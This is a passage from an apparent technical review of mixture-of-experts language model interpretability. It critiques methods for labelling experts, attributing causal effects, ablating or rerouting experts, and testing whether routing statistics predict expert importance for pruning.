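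This improves on routing statistics, because an expert that outputs only zeros would score zero. From each expert's 40 highest-scoring snippets, the authors gave a random 20 to the language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with the top three logit lens tokens at the most active points. The model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. To score the label, the same model was given 10 of the unused snippets and 10 snippets on which other experts in the layer were active, and judged which ones fit the label. The authors did this for roughly a thousand experts in 14 layers, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

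These scores cover only the snippets that produce an expert's largest outputs. The 40 snippets are fewer than one in 1,500 of those processed, yet an OLMoE expert runs on about one token in eight. The held-out snippets come from the same 40, so scores on them can't show whether the label fits the other text the expert processes. If Lasy and colleagues are right that each expert covers many unrelated topics, the label may describe only the topics that produce the largest outputs.

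A label can also score well and still misdescribe what an expert does. The label for expert 60 in OLMoE's layer 9, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", had an F1 of 0.88. After looking more closely, the authors concluded that the expert detects spelling patterns. For instance, it responds to "uru" in the company name GuruFocus and promotes similar fragments such as "ahan".

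### The LaTeX expert

The paper's best-known example is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE. It is labeled as closing LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting braces and formatting markers, and the scorer matched all 20 snippets correctly. The expert is most active on symbols such as **k** and **H** inside nested expressions, where it promotes tokens such as a double closing brace.

To test whether such experts have subjects or tasks, the authors grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, here in bits with a maximum of 1, to compare each expert with its layer's average. One score covers the tokens the expert receives and the other covers the tokens it promotes. For the LaTeX expert, they were:

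| Clusters | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 |

The expert receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promotes an unusual mix, and a routing log would not show this. The paper calls the second score "functional specialization", though it measures what the expert writes and not whether the model depends on it.

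Across OLMoE's late layers, the promoted-token scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The authors take this as evidence that late experts perform fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets, rather than cover broad domains. But merging categories can never increase the divergence between two distributions, so finer clusters should give higher scores for almost any expert. Even the LaTeX expert's score for received tokens rises about fivefold as the clusters get finer, compared with sevenfold for promoted tokens. The labels are better evidence for the fine-grained view, because many describe operations such as completing a phrasal verb or predicting a unit of measurement.

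Like the LaTeX expert, expert 47 in layer 11 has a label about LaTeX delimiters and commands. Accurate labels therefore may not show which expert, if any, the model needs for closing brackets.

### The trigger-target test

Good label scores don't prove that an expert affects the output, so Herbst and colleagues added a test under the heading "Causal Attribution". They picked 10 random experts from each of OLMoE's layers 4, 9 and 14. For each expert, they had Gemini write 20 new cases from the label alone, then checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ran the model and ranked the expert against all others in its layer by direct logit attribution to the target.

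On matched prompts, the expert was usually the top contributor or among the top eight. On control prompts, written for other experts in the same layer, it had almost no attribution, and in 80 per cent of cases the router had not selected it. The authors conclude that the expert level "captures the true causal mechanics of the model".

The control result is weaker than it looks because an unselected expert's attribution is zero by construction. In the 80 per cent of cases where the expert wasn't selected, the test would have given the same result whatever the expert had learned. Under even routing, a given expert would be unselected 87.5 per cent of the time, so the tested experts ran on control prompts somewhat more often than chance.

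Routing also explains part of the matched result. Only eight experts run, so ranking among the top eight contributors means little more than having been selected. Ranking first is more informative, since a selected expert would do so by chance one time in eight, but the paper's written summary combines the two measures. The combined result mainly shows that the labels predict which experts are selected on new text. This counts in the labels' favor, but as evidence of routing specialization.

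The test uses new sentences, but it is also not fully independent of the labels. Gemini was given the logit lens's top tokens when it wrote the labels, and the test measures promotion through the same unembedding matrix. Attribution to a single target can also mislead, because raising every token's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. An expert that did this could rank highly for "room" without making "room" any more likely.

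### What the direct path leaves out

Attribution can arguably be called causal. Herbst and colleagues argue that a component can influence the prediction only by writing to the residual stream, and attribution measures what the expert wrote. It also approximates how far the target's score would fall if the expert's vector were removed just before the final normalization, which is a causal quantity. Attribution therefore establishes the expert's share of the sum that produced the score.

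The claim that a model relies on an expert is about what would happen if the expert were removed while the model was running. Removing a component measures what McGrath and colleagues call its total effect, which includes the direct effect and any resulting changes in later layers. Those layers may compensate for the loss, or they may depend on the expert's output. Attention can also carry what an expert writes at one token to later positions, and attribution at the trigger word doesn't count that contribution.

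The two effects differ more for some components than for others. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) measured both for the 45 components with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla, a large dense model. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one attention head mattered mainly because later heads used its output. In *Successor Heads* (2023), which studies attention heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, the two measures gave similar results.

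An expert's depth should matter a great deal, because the direct path from an expert in OLMoE's layer 4 bypasses all 11 later layers. The paper describes logit-lens projections as noisy in early layers and relies mainly on routing scores there, yet a third of the tested experts come from layer 4.

The LaTeX expert is in layer 15, the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for it or use its output. Attribution would therefore approximate the effect of deleting an expert's output better there than in any other layer, apart from the error due to normalization. But the trigger-target test didn't include layer 15. Even if the LaTeX expert's attribution were large, the model might still predict the closing brace without it, because the other seven selected experts or earlier layers might already favour the brace strongly enough.

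The authors' advice is more cautious than their conclusion about causal mechanics. They recommend treating labels as "tentative summaries" and validating them with counterfactual tests, including ablations (removing the expert) and checks on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper doesn't report ablating any of its labelled experts. The authors also warn against using interpretability alone as a safety guarantee.

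An intervention in another study gives some support to the label for expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about predicting geographical sub-regions and state abbreviations. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) disrupted the model's processing of factual prompts and then restored this expert's output from the undisturbed run. This widened the true answer's lead over a false one by an average of 1.24 logits for facts about administrative location, compared with 0.02 for facts about genre. Each average covers only six or seven facts, and the comparison assumes that both papers number the experts alike and used sufficiently similar versions of the model. The gain for facts about continents, which are also geographical, was only 0.29.

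## Ways to intervene on an expert

The ablations that Herbst and colleagues recommend can take several forms. An experimenter can leave the expert's slot empty, give it to the next-ranked expert, or fill it with a stand-in vector. The experimenter must also decide what happens to the other experts' routing weights. These choices can change the measured effect of the same expert on the same token several-fold.

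### One token, five answers

Take a layer with three experts whose router scores are 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert outputs a single number instead of a vector: 4, 1 and 3. The layer runs the top two and computes a softmax over the selected pair only, the convention that *AIMER* (2026), a paper on pruning, sets out. The routing weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the layer outputs

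$$y = 0.731 \times 4 + 0.269 \times 1 = 3.19$$

An experimenter could intervene on expert 1 in at least five ways. Zeroing deletes its term and leaves the others unchanged. Zeroing with renormalized weights also rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, so expert 2 gets a weight of 1. Masking with rerouting excludes expert 1 before the router chooses, so expert 3 runs alongside expert 2. Replacement keeps expert 1's slot and weight but replaces its output with its average output over many tokens, here 3. A score change leaves expert 1 running but alters the router score that determines its weight.

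| Treatment of expert 1 | Layer's output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | |
| Zeroing | 0.27 | −2.92 |
| Zeroing, weights renormalized | 1.00 | −2.19 |
| Masking with rerouting | 1.54 | −1.66 |
| Replacement by average output | 2.46 | −0.73 |
| Router score lowered by 1 | 2.50 | −0.69 |

(The changes come from unrounded figures.) Zeroing gives an effect four times as large as replacement does. The reason is easiest to see by writing *g* for the expert's weight and *E* for its output. Both kinds of zeroing, and replacement, then change the layer's output by

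$$\Delta y = -g\,(E - r)$$

where *r* is a reference value. For zeroing, *r* is zero. For renormalized zeroing, it is the weighted average output of the other selected experts, which is 1 in the example. For replacement, it is the expert's own average. Each operation therefore measures how the expert differs from something, and an experimenter who reports "the effect of removing expert 1" has to specify what that something is.

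### Leaving the slot empty

Zeroing an expert's output measures how much the model relies on what that expert added, given the router's choices at that layer. When Engmann and colleagues zeroed single experts in OLMoE, the layer's output moved by an average distance of 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, about 41 times as far. In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the distance rose from 0.011 to 0.440. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth too, so the change relative to the whole stream may grow much less.

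*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats a common objection to zeroing, which is that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. This objection is weaker for experts than for attention heads, because an average OLMoE expert already contributes zero on the seven in eight tokens for which the router doesn't select it. But zeroing a selected expert leaves only seven contributing to the layer's total, which never happens in normal use.

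Renormalizing restores the total weight by enlarging the other experts' contributions. Renormalized zeroing therefore tests whether the expert adds something that the other selected experts don't. If expert 2's output in the example were 4, like expert 1's, zeroing expert 1 would still change the layer's output by −2.92, but renormalized zeroing would leave it unchanged.

Enlarging the survivors can do damage of its own. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer. The eight selected experts hold only 18 per cent of the router's softmax on average, so rescaling their weights to sum to one multiplies them by about 5.5. Running only four experts and rescaling again multiplies the weights by still more, and accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.65 percentage points. To separate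 the loss of experts from the change of scale, Chen and Yao ran the top *k*₁ experts but divided by the total probability of the top *k*₂:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T_{k_2}} p_j}, \qquad i \in T_{k_1}$$

Here *p_i* is expert *i*'s share of the full softmax, and *T_k* is the set of the *k* top-scoring experts. With four experts running, setting *k*₂ to 8 restored the weights to their trained scale and reduced the loss to 3.10 points. Setting it to 16 reduced the loss to 0.35 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent loss from removing four experts therefore came from the change in weights. This doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the weights from the effect of removing experts, because the best MMLU results needed weights below their trained scale. With six experts running, however, perplexity was lowest at the trained scale.

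*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After fine-tuning with some slots left empty, the model was consistently less accurate when the remaining weights were renormalized. Both experiments empty several slots at once, so the distortion from emptying one slot in eight should be smaller.

### Letting the next expert in

Masking with rerouting comes closest to permanently deleting an expert, since the router has to choose from the experts that remain. Experimenters usually set the expert's score to minus infinity, or to a very large negative number, before the top-*k* selection. The expert's weights stay intact, so the experimenter can undo the change. Salomone and colleagues used this method on Command A+, with renormalized weights, and confirmed that the masked experts received no tokens. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis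 of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) requires the same check before any conclusions about quality.

The effect of masking an expert also depends on the expert that replaces it. If expert 3's output in the example were 9.2 instead of 3, masking expert 1 would leave the layer's output almost unchanged, though zeroing expert 1 would still remove 2.92. A small effect under masking may therefore only reflect a good substitute. Conversely, the 1.80-nat rise in Command A+'s loss on Arabic text occurred despite any compensation from the next-ranked experts.

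Masking keeps the layer fairly close to normal operation, because the usual number of experts run and each output is one that an expert computed. But the substitute expert processes a token that the router would not normally have sent to it, and the resulting combination of experts may never otherwise occur on that kind of text.

The experimenter also has to choose how to weight the experts. In the example, the softmax over experts 2 and 3 gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The experimenter could instead keep the denominator from the original pair, so that expert 2 stays at 0.269 and expert 3 enters at 0.099. The layer would then output 0.57, a change of −2.63 instead of −1.66.

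*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such choices matter in four real models. In every comparison, the researchers removed the same half of each layer's experts and varied only what the layer computed in their place. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained with raw softmax probabilities as routing weights, while Moonlight and Granite were trained with weights rescaled over the selected experts. The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, in per cent.

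| Model | Intact | Average output | Rerouted, trained scale | Rerouted, other scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.76 | 49.09 | 51.48 | 48.08 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.15 | 59.84 | 61.19 | 56.52 |
| Moonlight | 71.48 | 60.24 | 60.06 | 58.38 |
| Granite | 61.82 | 45.27 | 46.74 | 44.65 |

In all four models, rerouting did better with the weight convention used in training. In OLMoE, rerouting does better than average outputs at the trained scale but worse at the other, so a researcher using the wrong scale could conclude that the next-ranked experts are worse than a constant vector. The comparison also somewhat favours average outputs, because Ali and colleagues removed experts with a low product of routing frequency and output variance, and an expert whose output varies little is close to its average.

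### Filling the slot with an average

Replacing an expert's output with its average removes only what varies from token to token. If an expert added the same vector to every token, this replacement would have no effect, even if the model depended heavily on that vector.

The choice of tokens to average over therefore matters for a claim such as "this expert handles Arabic". Suppose the expert raises the scores of all Arabic words whenever it runs on Arabic text. An average over Arabic tokens would preserve that contribution, so the test would miss it. An average over everything the expert processes would mostly remove it, if Arabic is a small part of the total.

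The effect of an intervention also depends on the task used to measure it. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts with average outputs, the models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their multiple-choice accuracy. But they kept only 5 to 65 per cent of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, and 0 to 17 per cent of their scores on writing code. An experimenter who tested only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the variation in those experts' outputs hardly mattered.

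Researchers first studied replacement values in dense models. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguished two ways a replacement value can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing adds misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state it never encountered in training. A measure of a component's contribution should count only the harm from deletion.

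They compared several methods:

- Zero ablation puts in zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average.
- Resample ablation puts in its value on another, randomly chosen input.
- Optimal ablation puts in the constant that does the least damage on average.

Like the average, the optimal constant carries no information about the particular input, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage under the other methods to spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 Small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the damage under optimal ablation was 11 per cent of that under zero ablation, 33 per cent of that under mean ablation and 18 per cent of that under resampling. By this measure, most of the damage under the older methods did not come from lost information. However, the optimal constant is fitted to the task, so it may help the model with that task in ways that an absent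 component couldn't.

Ali and colleagues also tried a method similar to spoofing in sparse models. They replaced each removed expert's output with that of the most similar surviving expert, at the original weight. Unlike an average, this output depends on the token, but accuracy was 1.3 to 3.7 points lower than with averages in all four models. Another expert's output seems to have been a worse substitute than a constant.

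Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Successor Heads* (2023) found little difference between mean and resample ablation of attention heads for one of its main results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because more components had to be kept to preserve the model's performance. Its explanation was that zeroing even an irrelevant component can put later ones into unfamiliar states.

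Later work suggests that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters little when a unit's average value is close to zero, because the two replacements are then almost the same. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the damage from the two methods across grammatical phenomena correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose units have averages very close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K performance by 40.6 per cent and mean ablation cut it by 36.3 per cent, a gap well within the variation between runs. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found zero ablation of attention heads harsher and more variable, and kept it only as a robustness check.

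These results come from individual units and attention heads, so they don't show which case applies to experts. An experimenter can find out by comparing the length of an expert's average output with the typical length of its outputs. If the average is relatively short, zeroing and replacement should give similar results.

### States the model never meets

An intervention is most informative if the altered state is one the model could have reached by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple geometric argument to show how easily an intervention can fail to meet this condition. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*),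 which is √2 *r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each coordinate came from a natural state.

Replacing one expert's output with its average, while leaving the other experts' outputs unchanged, can combine outputs that wouldn't normally occur together. The average may also be a value the expert never produces. For example, an expert that outputs 2 on half its tokens and 4 on the rest has an average of 3. Resampling avoids this second problem by using an output the expert produced on another token, but that output may still not fit with the other experts' outputs.

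Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless if they don't affect later computation, and pernicious if they activate pathways that are inactive in normal use. A pernicious departure can produce the result an experimenter hoped for through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that how far an intervention moves a model from its natural states is a poor guide to whether the result is misleading. In four dense models, they planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, then ran about 1.4 million interventions meant to flip an answer, for instance from "he" to "she". They switched the planted pathways off to identify the interventions that had succeeded only because of them. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural states identified these false successes worse than chance, scoring between 0.21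 and 0.46 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

A check further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the range of values they take in normal runs and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway caused unusual activity in individual neurons, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on such unusual activity, so the problem may often be rare. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 per cent relied on it in one demanding test of subject–verb agreement.

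Unlike Liu and Chen's interventions, which were designed to produce an answer, removing an expert usually destroys one. A false result would therefore be damage that has little to do with what the expert normally contributes. In sparse models, the intervention can also cause such damage by tipping a near tie in a later router, which then selects a different expert. Experimenters can check for this by logging the later routers' choices before and after the intervention.

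### Changing the router's scores

Changing an expert's router score can be much gentler than removing the expert. The masking study mentioned above also tested "soft" masking, which subtracts 2 or 5 from the score. Subtracting 5 from expert 1's score of 2 would drop it from the selection, just as full masking does. Subtracting 2 would tie it with expert 3 for second place. The same penalty may therefore exclude an expert on one token and only reduce its weight on another.

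Changing the weights given to experts and changing which experts run are very different interventions. When Chen and Yao kept the eight experts the router had selected in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but weighted them equally, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 50 per cent. When they chose the eight experts at random, it rose by 1,667 per cent. Changing router scores can alter both the weights and the selection, so studies that do this should report how often the selection changed.

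Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, used score changes to look for experts that strongly influence the output. They distinguished "domain" experts from "driver" experts in Mixtral-8x7B, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, using text from three areas: emotions in television dialogue, MMLU questions and school mathematics.

The label "domain expert" refers to routing specialization. An expert's score for a domain is its activation frequency in that domain multiplied by 1 − *H*, where *H* is the average of −*p* log *p* and *p* is the expert's routing weight. With natural logarithms, −*p* log *p* can't exceed 0.37, so 1 − *H* always lies between 0.63 and 1, and the ranking mostly follows activation frequency.

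For driver experts, Hu and colleagues add a perturbation of size 1 to the router scores, *z*, and measure the KL divergence between the original output distribution, *P*, and the perturbed one, *Q_i*:

$$\tilde z = z + \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{CE}(e_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q_i(X)\big)$$

Experts with a large causal effect (CE) count as drivers. Unlike the domain score, CE comes from a real intervention, but it doesn't isolate one expert. The paper describes *ε* both as a change to expert *i*'s score and as a vector of length 1 applied to the scores. If the vector were spread over all eight of Mixtral's scores, the effect couldn't be credited to any one expert. If it raised all eight equally, the softmax output wouldn't change.

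Changing one expert's score also changes the softmax weights of the other selected experts. Raising expert 2's score by 1 in the example makes both weights 0.5 and lowers the layer's output by 0.69. Expert 2's own term grows by 0.23, while expert 1's shrinks by 0.92, so most of the apparent effect of expert 2 comes from expert 1. Lowering expert 1's score by 1 has exactly the same result. In a model like Mixtral, which runs two experts per token, the change in output therefore can't be attributed to more of one expert rather than less of the other unless the selection changes.

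For small changes that leave the selection alone, and for weights that sum to one, the layer's output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = g_i\,(E_i - y)$$

An expert whose output equals the layer's total output therefore has no measured effect, even if zeroing it would severely degrade the model's predictions. KL divergence is also never negative, so a high value doesn't show whether the expert was helping or hurting.

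Hu and colleagues then tested both groups by multiplying their scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8 before the softmax. This is meant to give the experts more or less weight, but it does so only if the scores are positive. Subtracting 3 from every score in the example gives −1, −2 and −3 and leaves the routing weights and output unchanged. Multiplying expert 1's score by 0.8 now raises it from −1 to −0.8, and the layer's output rises by 0.11. With the original scores, the same multiplication lowers the output by 0.26. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would avoid this problem. In the reported results, scaling up always improved accuracy and scaling down always reduced it, which suggests that most of the targeted scores were positive, but the paper doesn't report their signs.

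The paper concludes that reducing the weight of driver experts does more damage than reducing that of domain experts. Its own text contradicts this for Mixtral on the emotion task, where accuracy starts at 0.5137 and falls to 0.4307 for domain experts but only to 0.4411 for driver experts. The results table has these two figures the other way round. The table is probably right, because a second measure of accuracy listed there also puts driver experts lower. In either case, the difference is about one percentage point, with no confidence interval. The table's figures give these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the scores are scaled down:

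| Model | Group | Emotions | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Domain | −7.3 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Mixtral | Driver | −8.3 | −4.9 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Domain | −5.5 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Driver | −9.3 | −8.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Domain | −7.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Driver | −11.0 | −6.1 | −1.0 |

Driver experts do more damage in seven of the nine comparisons, and both exceptions are on MMLU. When the scores are scaled up on mathematics, however, the two groups have identical accuracies to four decimal places in each of the three models. Scaling the same groups down gives different results, so the match is hard to explain unless someone copied a row by mistake.

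The broader pattern, that changing driver experts' scores affects accuracy more, is also less informative than it looks, since Hu and colleagues chose these experts because changing their scores changes the output. Neither results table includes randomly chosen experts for comparison, and the experiments don't zero or mask the drivers to test whether the models need them.

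## Does routing predict which experts matter?

An expert's causal importance is the amount by which a model's output or loss changes when an experimenter intervenes on that expert. Measured by loss over a body of text *D*, it is

$$I_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\left(L_t^{(-i)} - L_t\right)$$

where *L_t* is the loss at token *t* and *L_t*^(−*i*) is the loss at the same token with expert *i* removed. People who shrink a model by deleting its least-used experts assume that routing statistics predict this quantity. The most direct test found almost no such relation at individual tokens, although pruning experiments suggest that frequency of use still carries some information about an expert's total effect.

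### Experts that matter for every subject

A few experts have a large causal effect on a model's performance without specializing in any subject. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, studied three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Skipping these three whenever the router selected them raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, from 8.70 to 59.86. Skipping three random experts instead left it at 8.71, averaged over five runs. Skipping the original three also reduced the model's accuracy in reasoning mode on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from 88 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Nearly every answer repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

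The explanation involves attention sinks. In many language models, later tokens attend heavily to the first token, even if it means little. Su and colleagues trace this pattern to the three experts. The router gives them exceptionally high scores on the first token, and their outputs contain values as large as 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert in the model exceeds 63.5. The residual stream carries these values into later layers, where they draw attention to the first token. Removing the three experts reduced attention to the first token by roughly 90 per cent.

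The same experts stood out on English web text, Chinese exam questions, school mathematics and computer code, so none of them specializes in one subject. The damage still varied between tests. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 42.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 79.5 to about 76 per cent on ARC-easy, a set of simple science questions. A researcher who ran only those two tests might mistake these for mathematics experts.

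Counting how often the router selects each expert would be a poor way to find such experts, because the first token is only one of thousands in a long text. Loss can also understate their importance. Removing ten of them from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but reduced its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 79 per cent to zero.

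### Sixty comparisons

Engmann and colleagues tested whether statistics gathered over a whole corpus predict which of the experts running on a token matters more to the prediction at that token. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers from each and four statistics:

- Utilization rate is how often the router selects the expert.
- Activation norm is the average size of the expert's activations.
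- Mean routing weight is the expert's average weight when selected.
- Activation standard deviation is how much its activations vary.

For each combination of model, layer and statistic, they took 200 token positions from WikiText-2. Among the routed experts running at each position, they zeroed the one with the highest value of the statistic and recorded the change in loss, then did the same for the one with the lowest value. If removing the high-ranked expert raises the loss by 0.05 nats and removing the low-ranked one raises it by 0.02, the position contributes a difference of 0.03. A statistic that predicts importance should give a positive average difference.

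They summarized each set of 200 differences as Cohen's *d*, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that the high-ranked expert mattered more at about 58 per cent of positions. Because they ran 20 tests on each model, they required a *p*-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05. They also required the Wilcoxon test to give the same result, because it uses ranks and so is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

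None of the 60 combinations passed. The table summarizes the 15 values of *d* for each statistic.

| Statistic | Lowest *d* | Highest *d* | Average *d* | Positive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization rate | −0.131 | 0.163 | 0.03 | 10 of 15 |
| Activation norm | −0.095 | 0.157 | 0.06 | 14 of 15 |
| Mean routing weight | −0.095 | 0.129 | 0.01 | 8 of 15 |
| Activation standard deviation | −0.098 | 0.222 | 0.06 | 12 of 15 |

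To check that the method could detect an effect, they repeated it using each expert's routing weight for the token being tested. One of these 15 control tests passed, in OLMoE's last layer, where *d* was 0.231 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37). This weight can't help choose which experts to delete, because it isn't available until the model has processed the token up to that layer.

Engmann and colleagues conclude that corpus-level statistics don't support predictions about what removing an expert will do at a particular token. They add that pruning methods succeed because early layers are so redundant that removing almost any choice of experts looks harmless.

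### How much the null result shows

The confidence intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate, so many of the 60 results are compatible with a modest effect. If the true *d* were 0.1, a test on 200 positions would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in twenty. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are wide and claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect. They base their argument on the contrast with the control.

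That contrast is weak. The largest of the 60 null results, for activation standard deviation in Qwen's last layer, has a *d* of 0.222 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.36, almost the same as the control's. Engmann and colleagues dismiss it as noise because its Wilcoxon *p*-value is 0.036, although its *t*-test gives 0.002. But the control's Wilcoxon *p*-value is 0.019, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 that applies to the control tests. A consistent rule would accept both results or neither. (The conference abstract by Engmann and colleagues gives an upper bound of 0.17 for the 60 effects, which is right for all of them except this one.)

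The signs of the effects are also evidence against a pure null. For activation norm, 14 of the 15 values are positive, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent across layers, as they would be if there were no effect. If each sign were a coin toss, this many positive values would occur about one time in 2,000. The tests may not be fully independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that experts with larger activations matter slightly more. Activation norm describes what an expert computes, though, not how the router treats it. The two statistics that come purely from routing, utilization rate and mean routing weight, have average effects of only 0.03 and 0.01.

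A further analysis by Engmann and colleagues suggests that the connection between routing and importance weakens mainly between the layer's output and the model's final scores. Across the 60 routed experts in each of five Qwen layers, routing weight correlated at 0.56 to 0.74 with how far zeroing an expert moved the layer's output. Some correlation is inevitable because the weight multiplies the expert's output. The size of the change in the layer's output correlated with a measure of the effect on the final scores at only 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others.

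The experiment also tests only whether experts that are used heavily overall matter more on encyclopedia text, not specialization, such as whether an expert selected for Arabic matters for Arabic. Average loss on Wikipedia articles can even improve while other abilities decline. In one pruning result from *FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2026), deleting a quarter of OLMoE's experts lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 15.41 to 13.42, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.4 to 35.4 per cent.

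Routing may be a better guide to which experts matter for particular subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in six models by the size of its routing-weighted contribution on nine groups of text, such as code, medicine and mathematics. They looked for experts with an unusually large share of the neurons that ranked highly for only one group. The router tended to select those experts for the same group of text, with median correlations between 0.37 and 0.67 across the models. Part of this correlation arises because neurons in busy experts accumulate higher scores. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tokens each expert received, the medians fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. The scores also measure the size of contributions, which is not the same as causal importance.

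Engmann and colleagues note further limits on their result. They removed one expert at one position, while pruning in practice removes many experts everywhere and is often followed by more training to repair the damage. All three models run between 6.7 and 12.5 per cent of their routed experts on each token, and models such as Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, may behave differently.

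### What pruning experiments add

The strongest reply from the pruning literature is that an expert's total effect depends on how often it runs. Suppose the router selects expert A on 20 per cent of tokens and expert B on 5 per cent, and removing either raises the loss by 0.02 nats on each token where it would have run. Engmann and colleagues' test would find no relation between utilization and importance, because the two experts matter equally on any token where both run. But deleting A would raise average loss by 0.004 nats, and deleting B would raise it by only 0.001. Utilization therefore correctly identifies B as the better expert to delete.

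Li and Xu build this into their pruning criterion. For each expert, they compute

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \Phi(r_t) - \Phi(r_t - c_i(t)) \right\rVert^2$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *r_t* is the residual stream after the expert layer, *c_i(t)* is the expert's weighted output and Φ is the next normalization. Tokens where the expert doesn't run contribute zero, so the score equals the expert's selection frequency multiplied by the average disturbance when it is selected. An expert whose output points in the same direction as the residual stream scores low even if the output is large, because it mainly changes the stream's length, which the normalization largely cancels.

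Criteria for pruning experts differ in whether they include frequency. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduces REAP.

| Criterion | Score for expert *i* | Includes frequency? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of tokens it receives | Yes |
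| Expert activation norm | Sum of its output lengths over those tokens | Yes |
| Mean activation norm | Average output length over those tokens | No |
| REAP | Average of routing weight times output length over those tokens | No |
| FN-Prune | Average disturbance over all tokens | Yes |

Li and Xu compared their criterion with frequency in the same version of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues used, deleting the same number of experts from every layer. With half the experts gone, perplexity was 49.14 under the frequency ranking and 32.48 under theirs. Loss was 1.16 and 0.75 nats higher, respectively, than in the intact model. With a quarter gone, the choice of ranking made little difference.

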